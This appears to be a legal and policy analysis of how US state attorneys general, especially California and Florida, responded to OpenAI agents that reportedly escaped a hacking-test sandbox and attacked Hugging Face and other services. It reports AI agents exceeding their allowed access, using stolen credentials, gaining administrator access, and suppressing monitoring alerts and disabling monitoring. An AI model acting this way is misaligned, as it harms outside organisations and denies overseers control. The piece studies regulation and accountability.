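He did not tie this responsibility to SB 53, the state's law on frontier models. The California Attorney General's Office named two new laws on chatbots and toys that it was ready to enforce, but did not name SB 53. The omission may mean little, since SB 53 was already in force and the other two were not. Infobae's *Una coalición de fiscales estatales de EEUU pide al Congreso una regulación* (2026), citing Politico, reported that California was speeding up enforcement of its new AI safety laws.

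The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was by then running its own inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Singh called it the first official US enforcement action to look into rogue agents. That can be true only of federal action, because Alabama had issued its subpoena almost six weeks before the FTC confirmed its inquiry. Bonta moved faster than either of them, suing OpenAI on 16 November, less than seven weeks after serving his subpoena.

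### A letter to Congress

On 24 September, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, led a second letter, this time to the leaders of both parties in Congress. Its 26 signatories came from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026) gives the correct total, but the headline of ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) undercounts the signatories.

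The coalition called itself bipartisan, but Oklahoma's Gentner Drummond seems to be the only Republican state attorney general who signed. He is also the only person who signed both this letter and the one Bird led in August. Both parties agreed that runaway agents were dangerous, but Republicans mostly wrote to the company and Democrats mostly wrote to Congress. If the 38 states had sent Congress one letter, they would have passed the 36 signatures that the National Association of Attorneys General requires before it endorses legislation.

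The 26 signatories asked Congress for:

- federal oversight of safety tests, run by specialists under uniform standards;
- a coordinated government response to safety incidents, with published findings so that companies can correct the flaws quickly;
- company leaders who can make safer decisions "unburdened by profit maximization";
- international cooperation on the pace of AI development;
- rules that leave state AI laws in place and let state attorneys general enforce the federal ones.

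The third request resembles the rule on profit that California and Delaware obtained from OpenAI a year earlier. The attorneys general of both states signed the letter, in effect asking Congress to extend that rule to companies that had never been charities.

The letter is also the clearest sign that many attorneys general have understood the technical problem. They explained that training models by rewarding them for reaching a goal can lead them to take risky actions, and that the industry had known this for years. They wrote that the agents' actions would have been crimes if a human had taken them, which is close to one of the routes to catastrophe in SB 53. They warned that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system, critical infrastructure, and national security", but did not claim that the July attack was itself a catastrophe.

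The attorneys general also wrote that they were working to hold AI companies accountable under existing state laws, but that "federal oversight is urgently needed to prevent future disasters". They seem to think their job is to deal with companies that have already done something wrong, and that prevention is Washington's job. Donald Trump's response was not encouraging. Five days after the letter, he and six technology companies signed the White House pact, which is voluntary.

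### How Florida's chatbot case reached the frontier

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought prevention through a state court instead of leaving it to the federal government. He used a lawsuit he had filed in June for other reasons.

The suit grew partly out of a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people and wounded six others. Prosecutors reviewed the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, which allegedly advised him on the attack, and opened a criminal investigation in the spring of 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office later filed a civil complaint alleging that ChatGPT had aided mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, addicted children and weakened users' ability to think critically. The claims rest on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act.

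At that stage, Uthmeier said that OpenAI and Altman should open "their checkbook" and add parental controls to the chatbot, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Impact on Users Facing State AG Scrutiny* (2026). But the complaint attributed all the harms to OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race", so the state could easily extend the case by blaming the same quest for the escaped agents.

On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* lists six things the injunction would forbid while the case is pending. Five concern ChatGPT and its users, such as offering it to minors in Florida or misrepresenting how safe it is. The sixth would bar OpenAI from "developing any artificial intelligence models without independent third-party guardrails and approval".

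Much of the evidence for that request dated from after June. It included the attack on Hugging Face, an attack on a service that distributes code, attempts to hack US government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian government portal for health statistics (Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*). Uthmeier also quoted Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his earlier employer, of "gambling with our lives".

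None of these incidents seems to have harmed anyone in Florida. They may help Uthmeier argue that OpenAI misdescribes its products as safe and that waiting for a trial would be dangerous. But the statute covers unfair or deceptive trade practices, and the incidents are weaker evidence that developing a new model is in itself such a practice.

### "Tie them to the mast"

The motion's most original argument is that OpenAI had already asked for something like this. Earlier in September, Altman had agreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "we need to pace the frontier", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). OpenAI's head of global affairs had called for mandatory national rules. Uthmeier's lawyers therefore called theirs "a rare request for an injunction where the Defendants themselves have publicly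 endorsed it". They compared the company to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In a video, Uthmeier said Altman could join the request if he meant what he had said about slowing down.

OpenAI did not join it. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed out that the company had paused training of its most capable models three days earlier and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. He said OpenAI wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

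The reply is fair, and Altman's statements were not consent to an injunction. Unlike Odysseus, who asked his crew to tie up only him, OpenAI asked for rules that would bind its competitors too. A company can consistently believe that everyone should slow down and that slowing down alone would only let someone less careful take the lead.

They may still be useful to Florida as evidence, because it is awkward for OpenAI's lawyers to call the danger speculative when the company's chief executive has publicly agreed that the pace is a problem. The state's lawyers similarly used OpenAI's admissions that it does not fully understand how its models work.

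OpenAI can argue that the court does not need to order a pause in training when the company has already paused. Florida can answer that OpenAI could resume training whenever it declared itself confident, without anyone outside the company having to agree. The suit was still pending in early December.

### Could a Florida court stop development elsewhere?

The requested ban on offering ChatGPT to minors would apply only in Florida, but the requested ban on development, as reported, has no geographic limit. A Florida judge would therefore in effect decide what OpenAI's engineers in San Francisco could do.

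The court can probably hear the case, since Floridians use ChatGPT. In *Ford Motor Company v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the US Supreme Court let a Montana court hear a claim against Ford over a crash in the state, even though Ford had built and first sold the car elsewhere. An injunction binds a company wherever it operates. If the company disobeys, the judge can fine it for contempt, and a company with customers and revenue in Florida cannot easily ignore the fines.

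It is much less clear that Florida's law covers the conduct. Training an unreleased model in another state is not obviously a trade practice aimed at anyone in Florida. The Supreme Court held in *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996) that a state may not punish a company to change its lawful conduct in other states. That case was about punitive damages, but OpenAI could raise the same objection to an injunction. California requires disclosures from frontier developers but does not require them to get approval before training a model.

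Uthmeier could reply that an escaped agent, like pollution, does not stop at state lines. States have won cases over pollution from other states. In 1907 the Supreme Court sided with Georgia against copper smelters in Tennessee whose fumes were destroying Georgia's forests. But Georgia had sued in the Supreme Court, which exists partly to settle disputes that cross state lines, rather than asking a Georgia county judge to close the smelters.

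No American agency licenses AI models, so the court would also have to pick a private evaluator to do the approving, or accept one that the parties proposed, and then settle arguments about whether its tests were good enough. The idea is less far-fetched than it would have been a year earlier, because OpenAI pledged in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, though that is a much smaller step than letting them forbid a project.

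A narrower order would have better prospects. A judge could forbid OpenAI to offer any new model in Florida until an independent evaluator had tested it, which would regulate sales within the state. OpenAI might then choose to have every new model tested rather than leave Florida out. But the order would not prevent another attack like the one in July, which began in an internal test and partly involved an unreleased model.

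### Which actions concern catastrophic risk

The two letters and California's investigation are directly about loss of control, and none of them relied on a harmed child or a deceived customer. The August letter, though, was about one company's hacking tests. Only the letter to Congress covered the wider dangers, and its signatories were asking Congress to act rather than acting themselves.

Alabama's investigation covers the same subject but relies on a consumer protection statute. If the state sues, it may have to argue about what OpenAI told consumers instead of how it contains its agents. A settlement could still include terms on containment, because a company can agree to more than a court would order.

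Florida mostly uses catastrophic risk to support a case about other issues. Its lawyers wrote of "potentially civilization-ending endeavors", but five of the six orders they requested would do little about them. The sixth, which would limit development, would do more than almost anything else a state has asked for, if a judge granted it. But it is also the easiest to drop, because Uthmeier could win protections for children, give up the limits in a settlement, and still tell voters he had beaten OpenAI.

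## What does California's lawsuit against OpenAI argue, and could it succeed?

California is asking for less in its lawsuit than Florida is in its motion, because OpenAI could keep developing models as long as it tested them safely. Attorney General Rob Bonta claims that the company misled the public about its safeguards and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. The claim about misleading statements is probably more likely to succeed. The nuisance claim would do more for safety, because it concerns the testing itself, but the precedents for it are mixed. The state has not yet had to prove any of its allegations.

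### What the state alleges

Bonta filed the 31-page complaint in the San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He is suing OpenAI Group PBC, which builds the models, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit above it, and 100 unnamed "Does", placeholders that let the state add defendants later. Rijo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*, reports that the state's lawyers do not separate the two OpenAI entities' actions. They tie the Foundation to the case through its power to choose the company's board and its duty to oversee safety. The Foundation could reply that it ran no tests. Fining it would be awkward, because the money would come from a charity whose assets Bonta is supposed to protect.

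The first claim, under the Unfair Competition Law, is largely about OpenAI's public statements. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, in environments that could contain them. The state says the company actually broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face.

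The second claim, public nuisance, is about danger to everyone else. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), Bonta's office argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". A Reuters story in Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of interfering with Californians' use of their property by disrupting local organizations and services. Reuters calls the suit the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

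OpenAI has called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident", while Bonta's lawyers call it "entirely foreseeable". Both descriptions could be right. An attack can be the first of its kind and still be foreseeable if there were warnings, so its novelty may not help OpenAI's defense much. The state's lawyers point out that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Some of its staff had also linked suspicious agent activity to the test two weeks before the attack.

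### More than 80 losses of control

The most widely reported allegation is that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Rijo, OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of these incidents publicly. If so, only OpenAI and perhaps the attorney general's office know about the other 50 or more.

Bonta has made the number sound worse than it may be. He described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", and Rijo notes that his press release calls them "cyber incidents". His lawyers were more careful in the complaint, where they counted losses of control, only some of which were attacks on outsiders. They allege that in one attack agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Another incident might be an agent visiting a website it wasn't supposed to visit. The figure shows that OpenAI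 lost control often, but until the list is public, we can tell little about how dangerous most of the incidents were.

The gap between 27 and 80 could itself become evidence. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain". If the company knew of 50 more incidents and didn't disclose them, Bonta could argue that this promise was misleading too. OpenAI might answer that it was still reviewing them.

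Bonta also alleges that OpenAI stonewalled his investigation. His office says the company refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that it left "detailed questions" unanswered. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports a further accusation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively.

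Neither legal claim depends on the stonewalling, but it may explain why Bonta sued so soon after his subpoena. A judge can set deadlines and penalize a company that withholds documents, and trial evidence is usually public. Even if California won nothing else, outsiders might learn what the 80 incidents were.

### Did the attack fall under SB 53?

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, fits the Hugging Face attack poorly. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported soon after the attack became public that the law did not require OpenAI to report it. The reason lies in how the law defines its four kinds of critical safety incident.

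| Kind of incident | What it requires | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with or theft of model weights | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk that materializes | Harm from an event on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Nothing reported on that scale |
| Loss of control | Death or bodily injury | Control lost, but no reported injury |
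| Deception of the developer | Deceptive techniques that subvert controls or monitoring, and materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The third row is the most striking. Hundreds of agents escaped from a frontier developer, but the "loss of control" category in the state's frontier model law doesn't apply because nobody was physically injured.

Only the fourth kind remains, and the argument over it has three parts. First, SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably does not apply. Second, the state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI. Their messages on an unauthorized board may not count as deception if nobody was watching the board, and using stolen credentials deceives the company whose server accepts them, not OpenAI. Third, the state would have to prove that the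 episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is plausible because the law includes unsupervised cyberattacks among the ways a catastrophe can happen, but experts would disagree.

A later disclosure is a better candidate. The Associated Press reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The agents were apparently doing ordinary internal work, so the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. If they actually used this ability to hide something from staff, the incident would come close to meeting the fourth definition.

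SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's alleged violation of its internal policies would breach that requirement only if those policies were part of the framework it adopted under the law in May.

Bonta may not be relying on SB 53. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and IBTimes UK does not mention SB 53 in its account of the two claims. But the caption does not rule out a claim based on SB 53, since the state could argue that violating it is an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

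California most likely led with older laws because they require less proof. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state does not have to prove an injury, a catastrophic risk or a breach of a particular document. It can also ask for a court order changing how OpenAI works, whereas SB 53 allows only a fine. This explanation is an inference from the text of the laws, as Bonta has not publicly explained his choice.

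OpenAI could object that the legislature considered AI incidents in 2025, chose a narrow definition and left other incidents unregulated. The California Supreme Court dealt with a similar objection in *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999). It held that a plaintiff cannot use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct the legislature has permitted, but that failing to prohibit conduct does not permit it. SB 53 lists which incidents a developer must report. It doesn't permit a developer to run insecure tests, and it preserves duties under other laws, so this objection will probably fail.

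### Were OpenAI's assurances misleading?

OpenAI may argue that statements about its internal testing are not advertising, but California has a useful precedent in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had issued press releases and letters defending working conditions at the factories that made its shoes. The state's supreme court held that consumers could challenge these statements as false advertising, even though the statements said nothing about the quality of the shoes. The same reasoning probably applies to an AI company's statements about its internal testing.

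The state still has to show that the statements were likely to deceive people. An assurance of constant oversight is specific enough to test, and KPBS reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The state's case will depend on the exact words OpenAI used and on whether it published them before or after it knew about the gaps in its monitoring.

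It is harder to establish whether anyone cared about OpenAI's assurances. A student who uses ChatGPT to revise for an exam has probably never read about the company's test environments, and OpenAI will say that nobody chose its product because of them. The state can answer that business customers ask about security, and that public concern about rogue AI made the assurances valuable to OpenAI.

The Unfair Competition Law also covers unfair practices that involve no false statement. One test California courts have used weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness, which would let the judge consider the testing itself. The state's summary, in Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), includes "deficient safety procedures" as well as misleading statements.

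IBTimes UK also reports an allegation that OpenAI allowed its agents to access other organizations' systems without permission. California's computer crime law punishes people who knowingly access systems this way. If the state relies on that law, OpenAI will say that no human at the company knew what the agents were doing. Courts have hardly begun to decide when an AI agent's act counts as its developer's, so this argument would be slower and harder to win than others available to the state.

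### What would a penalty come to?

The law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant but does not define a violation, so the total depends almost entirely on what the judge counts as one. The table assumes that both OpenAI entities pay the maximum.

| What counts as a violation | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each day that a misleading statement stayed online for a year | 365 | $1.8 million |
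| Each time a Californian read the statement (a hypothetical figure) | 100,000 | $500 million |
| Each weekly ChatGPT user | 900 million | $4.5 trillion |

The first total is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, and less than one maximum fine under SB 53. The fourth is absurd because it would be nine times the value of the whole company, which was about $500 billion in October 2025, based on Microsoft's valuation of its roughly 27% stake in OpenAI Group at about $135 billion. It would also count hundreds of millions of people who do not live in California and never saw the statement.

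California's best-known recent case on how to count violations is *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), about misleading marketing of surgical mesh implants. The trial judge counted each time the company circulated misleading material and found about 275,000 violations of two consumer protection laws. He set the penalty at $1,250 each, half the maximum, for a total of $344 million. The appeals court accepted the method but removed about $42 million because the state had not proved what sales representatives said to doctors.

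To prove each violation, Bonta's office would therefore have to identify particular statements by OpenAI and estimate how many Californians received them. A blog post about test environments has far fewer readers than ChatGPT has users, but a post from a company this famous could plausibly be read 100,000 times.

Judges have a lot of freedom in setting penalties. In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), a case about misleading price comparisons on a shopping website, the appeals court approved a $6.8 million penalty that the trial judge had calculated by the day, although the site had a very large number of customers. Judges must also consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful, and how much the defendant can afford. The state's lawyers seem to have these factors in mind when they blame OpenAI's pursuit of growth and quote a 2017 internal message suggesting it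 "just flip to a for-profit". A penalty between a few million and a few hundred million dollars seems more likely than either extreme.

The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits may be hard to calculate because the tests that went wrong earned nothing directly.

### Is unsafe testing a public nuisance?

To count as a public nuisance in California, conduct must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. Courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. Interference is usually unreasonable if the harm outweighs the usefulness of the conduct.

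The state's best precedent is *People v. ConAgra* (2017). An appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older California homes because they had promoted it for indoor use decades earlier, knowing that it could poison children. The court required both promotion and knowledge of the danger, so selling the paint was not enough to make them liable. But the remedy was preventive. The companies later settled for $305 million, which was for removing the hazard from homes, including those where no child had yet been poisoned.

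Courts ruled the other way in two opioid cases. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioid painkillers. It reasoned that the company had no control over the drugs after selling them, and that the harm fell on individual patients rather than on a right shared by the public. The same month, a California trial judge rejected similar claims by three counties and the city of Oakland, finding that they had not proved that misleading marketing led doctors to write inappropriate prescriptions.

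Most of these problems are smaller for California. OpenAI itself was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it is more like a factory with leaking pipes than a drug company whose product others misused. There was also no long chain of people, like the doctors and patients in a drug case, between its conduct and the harm. Florida's position is weaker because its suit asks a court to declare the marketing and sale of ChatGPT a public nuisance, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. That is much closer to the claim that failed in Oklahoma.

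The objection about public rights is more serious. The agents broke into Hugging Face and four other online services, each of which could sue for its own losses, and several private injuries do not automatically add up to a public one. Hugging Face is based in New York, and another alleged target was the Australian government, so the state will need to prove which Californian organizations suffered and how badly. Bonta's broader answer is that OpenAI's testing threatens the public because it endangers anyone whose computer is connected to the internet.

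That answer relies on attacks that have not happened. KPBS reports that the suit raises possible attacks on power grids, hospitals, emergency services and banks. Courts have sometimes acted against a nuisance before it caused damage. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical waste landfill beneath the village of Wilsonville and remove the waste, after experts testified that it would probably contaminate the area. But in *Koll-Irvine Center v. County of Orange* (1994), a California appeals court held that property owners' fear that a nearby airport's fuel tanks would explode did not amount to a private nuisance. An attorney general, who represents the public, may have more room than a neighbour to sue over future harm, but will still need to show more than fear of an attack.

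Bonta does have more evidence, because the agents have already escaped and attacked outsiders. OpenAI will focus on whether hacking a software platform shows that agents could cause a power grid to fail. The judge may not have to settle that question, because the attacks that have already happened might be enough to justify better containment.

OpenAI can also argue that it needs hacking tests to learn how dangerous a model is. California has a better answer than the 15 attorneys general who told OpenAI in August to stop such tests, because California objects only to unsafe testing. The state has to show only that OpenAI could have run the tests securely, not that the tests are worthless.

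### What a judge could order

California wants OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). Those are the right subjects for a court order, but the order would need details, because a judge can hardly punish a company for disobeying an order to test "safely". It might, for example, require that machines used for hacking tests have no physical connection to the internet, or that a person respond to every serious alert within an hour.

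Ordering OpenAI to match its competitors might change little. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, writes that METR and similar nonprofits have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or restrain the models with written instructions. The court would probably need its own expert, and the order would need regular updates as models improved.

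OpenAI's best defence against an injunction may be that it has already changed, since judges normally issue injunctions to prevent misconduct that is likely to happen again. After the attack, OpenAI promised more isolated test environments and more spending on stopping misbehaving agents quickly. Bonta's lawyers can point to OpenAI's October disclosure about disabled monitoring, and to a research report published a month later, in which the company's researchers found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If the researchers are right, this year's fixes may not work on next year's models.

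Those promises also make a settlement easier to imagine. OpenAI could agree to make them binding, with an outside inspector and penalties for lapses, and could truthfully say it was already doing most of what they require. The state has financial reasons to accept. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI brought $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta is unlikely to want to cripple the company. A detailed settlement would probably do more for safety than a large fine.

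Without a settlement, OpenAI will probably first file a demurrer, which asks the court to throw out the case because the allegations would not break the law even if true. OpenAI has 30 days to respond after the state serves the complaint, so its first filing may not be due until mid-December. The nuisance claim is more likely to fail at the demurrer stage. If the case survives, a judge rather than a jury will probably decide it, since the California Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury when the government seeks penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta has continued to argue his case in public, writing in his 22 November newsletter that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

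### "Singled out"

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading developers have recognized, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. Bonta has announced no suit against Anthropic, although it is also based in San Francisco and within his jurisdiction.

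Arguing that other companies do the same rarely works as a legal defence. A driver can't escape a speeding fine by pointing out that other cars were going just as fast. California also has reasons to begin with OpenAI, including the scale of the Hugging Face attack and the number of incidents the company has admitted.

Similar accidents at other labs are more useful to OpenAI as evidence that it acted reasonably. If every leading developer struggles to contain its agents, perhaps the problem is unsolved and OpenAI was not careless. But courts do not let an industry set its own standard of care. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios for that purpose, but the appeals court still held the owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.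 The other labs' accidents may even help Bonta, since they make the danger look more foreseeable.

OpenAI's complaint is stronger as a policy argument. A settlement with one company would not bind its competitors, and OpenAI could lose ground to a lab with weaker safeguards. But if a judge ruled that insecure testing can be a public nuisance, every AI company in California would have reason to check its own test environments.

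### Suing over a company's own disclosures

Much of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI. The company told his office about the 80 losses of control, published a technical report on the attack, and disclosed in October that agents could disable its monitoring. Its November paper on supervision is the kind of research that safety advocates want companies to publish. If these disclosures become exhibits against OpenAI, lawyers at AI labs will advise researchers to write less down. Outsiders, who already depend heavily on what the companies choose to tell them, would then know less about dangerous models.

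This is a real drawback, and California law addresses a similar one. If a shopkeeper repairs a broken stair after a customer falls, the customer generally can't use the repair to prove that the shopkeeper was negligent, because otherwise shopkeepers might leave stairs broken. But the rule generally doesn't protect a report on why the stair broke. OpenAI may therefore have some protection against its new safeguards being used as evidence of negligence, but probably not against its incident reports being used that way.

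The objection would be stronger if the companies had been more candid. Reuters reports that OpenAI and others often disclosed escapes weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The state alleges that OpenAI published about a third of the incidents it knew of. Bonta is also suing over assurances that OpenAI gave before the attack, and he would have a much weaker case if the company had described its test environments accurately from the start.

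Bonta could still reduce the damage. US pilots who report an unintentional safety violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, and aviation authorities learn from the reports. Similarly, a settlement could have OpenAI pay less for incidents it reports promptly and more for those it conceals. Even without a settlement, Bonta could say publicly that he will treat prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency. Other labs will probably study how he treats OpenAI's reports before they decide what to put in their own.

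## How have safety advocates tried to engage attorneys general?

Safety advocates have sent attorneys general complaints and petitions, helped pass laws for them to enforce, and filed briefs in court cases that involve them. Most of this work has had no visible result, though SB 53, which advocates supported, gave California's attorney general a new power. People who have worked at AI companies have had a more visible effect, because state lawyers quote their warnings in court. In November 2026, four nonprofits asked a California judge to freeze the development of more powerful models, without the support of any attorney general.

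### Complaints and petitions

Anyone can complain to an attorney general, but the office doesn't have to act or reply. It rarely confirms an investigation, so people who complain may never learn whether anyone read their evidence. The Midas Project is in that position with the SB 53 complaint it made in February 2026.

Attorneys general have taken more action after complaints about chatbots. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and its allies asked the attorneys general of all 50 states to investigate chatbots from Character.AI and Meta that posed as licensed therapists. Texas opened an investigation of both companies two months later, and Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over chatbots that allegedly posed as doctors. The complaint may have helped, but reporters were covering the same chatbots, so both offices could have acted without it.

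The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring has the strongest claim to have had an effect. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), from nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders, asked Rob Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Tyler Whitmer, founder of the small nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, helped lead the parallel Not For Private Gain campaign. OpenAI dropped its first restructuring plan a month after the petition, and said it did so after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

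These campaigners had an advantage over most complainants because OpenAI needed both offices not to object. That advantage mostly disappeared once the deal was done. Russell reports that EyesOnOpenAI had called on Bonta several times before it asked him to look into the Cerebras contract. He does not appear to have announced an investigation.

### Briefings and expert advice

Private briefings leave little public trace, so it is hard to know who advises attorneys general on frontier AI. The technical explanation in the September 2026 letter to Congress suggests that someone in their offices understands the subject. The signatories could have learned the technical details from advocates, their own staff or newspapers.

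Outside advice also matters less to an office like Bonta's, which planned to hire its own technologists, according to Jenner & Block. Its staff can read subpoenaed documents, which an advocacy group normally can't.

The most useful expert help so far may have been METR's public findings on the Hugging Face hack, which any state could use without asking OpenAI for anything. METR published them two days after Alabama announced its subpoena.

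Several of the best-known safety groups have taken their case to Congress rather than to attorneys general. Public Citizen published a letter about the hack that asked Congress to establish safeguards. Its signers included Encode, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI rules. Going to Congress makes sense for groups that want national rules, but it meant that the advocates and the 26 attorneys general were petitioning the same legislature.

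### Laws for attorneys general to enforce

Advocates have had more success with legislation. Encode had only three full-time employees when it worked on SB 53, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). Its influence on the bill is easier to document than the influence of a complaint, because a bill has a public history. Legislators, the governor and the companies also shaped the text.

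OpenAI served subpoenas on two of the advocacy groups, Encode and the Midas Project, during the campaign for SB 53. The Decoder reports that the company wanted private communications about the bill and information about the groups' contacts and funders, especially Elon Musk. OpenAI said the subpoenas were meant to preserve evidence for its legal fight with Musk. Encode had asked to file a brief in support of Musk, which gave OpenAI some reason to look into the group but doesn't explain why a case about OpenAI's corporate structure required messages about a state safety bill. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, called it intimidation. Whatever OpenAI intended, a group with three employees can't easily pay lawyers to answer a demand like that.

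In New York, The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, supported the RAISE Act throughout the 2025 session. The state's attorney general will be able to seek penalties under the Act starting in January 2027. Neither the RAISE Act nor SB 53 requires an attorney general to investigate, so advocates still have to persuade the office to use the law after it passes.

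Advocates also have to protect these laws from Congress, and they have worked closely with child-safety groups to do so. In 2025 Encode joined Common Sense Media, Fairplay (which opposes marketing to children) and the Young People's Alliance in leading a coalition against a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws. Forty attorneys general also wrote to Congress opposing the ban. It threatened laws on chatbots as much as laws on catastrophic risk, so no one in the alliance had to compromise. The Senate removed the ban, but it had so many opponents that it is impossible to say how much any of them influenced the decision.

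### Court briefs

A group that is not a party to a case can ask to file an amicus brief, which gives the judge an outside argument. This is a cheap way to help an attorney general, who has to defend state laws when companies challenge them. In July 2026 the Open Markets Institute (2026), which campaigns against monopolies, joined a brief in *X.AI v. Bonta*, a federal appeal in which xAI is trying to block a California law that makes developers of generative AI disclose information about their training data. A lower court had refused to block the law. The brief's signatories asked the appeals court to uphold that decision, arguing that governments have long been able to require factual disclosures about commercial products.

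The case matters for catastrophic risk because SB 53 also relies on compelled disclosure. If xAI won on free speech grounds, a frontier developer might use the ruling to challenge the duty to publish a safety framework. Safety groups therefore have a stake in the case even if they don't care much about training data.

In April 2025, a dozen former OpenAI employees also asked to file a brief in Musk's case against OpenAI. They offered evidence that no policy group could supply about what the company had once promised its staff.

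### Insiders' warnings in the states' cases

State lawyers have since used insiders' words to support their own cases. Florida did this in its original complaint, three months before it asked for limits on new models. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports the allegation that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing. To support a case about children and shootings, the state also cited an admission by OpenAI's preparedness team, which evaluates catastrophic risks, that safety testing of GPT-4o had been "squeezed" and was "not the best way to do it".

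In September, Florida's lawyers added Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. According to WLRN, he wrote that his two former employers were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Florida filed its motion 20 days after he resigned. His resignation plainly influenced the motion's contents, but it can't have influenced the decision to sue OpenAI, because Florida had sued in June.

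In its complaint, the California Department of Justice quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Quoting people who know the company's systems helps the state answer the objection that it is suing over science fiction. Again, there is no sign that the warning caused the suit, and Bonta had been investigating the hack since September.

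Quoting someone in a complaint is much easier than getting the quotation admitted at trial. Courts generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true, because the other side can't question the speaker. There are exceptions, especially for statements by a company's own representatives, but a former employee's post on X probably doesn't qualify. Florida would have to call Coxon as a witness, and OpenAI's lawyers would ask how much he knew about the company's work after he left. If he testified about what he had seen there, that would help the state more than public warnings.

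### SB 53's route to the attorney general

SB 53 protects safety staff who report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not protect what they tell journalists or advocacy groups or post online, although other laws may sometimes do so. Developers may not use a contract, including a confidentiality agreement, to block a protected report.

If an engineer on a safety team sends evidence of a skipped test to Encode instead of the attorney general, SB 53 does not protect her, and the company might sue her for breaking her contract. A safety group can still help by finding her a lawyer and making sure she goes to the right office first.

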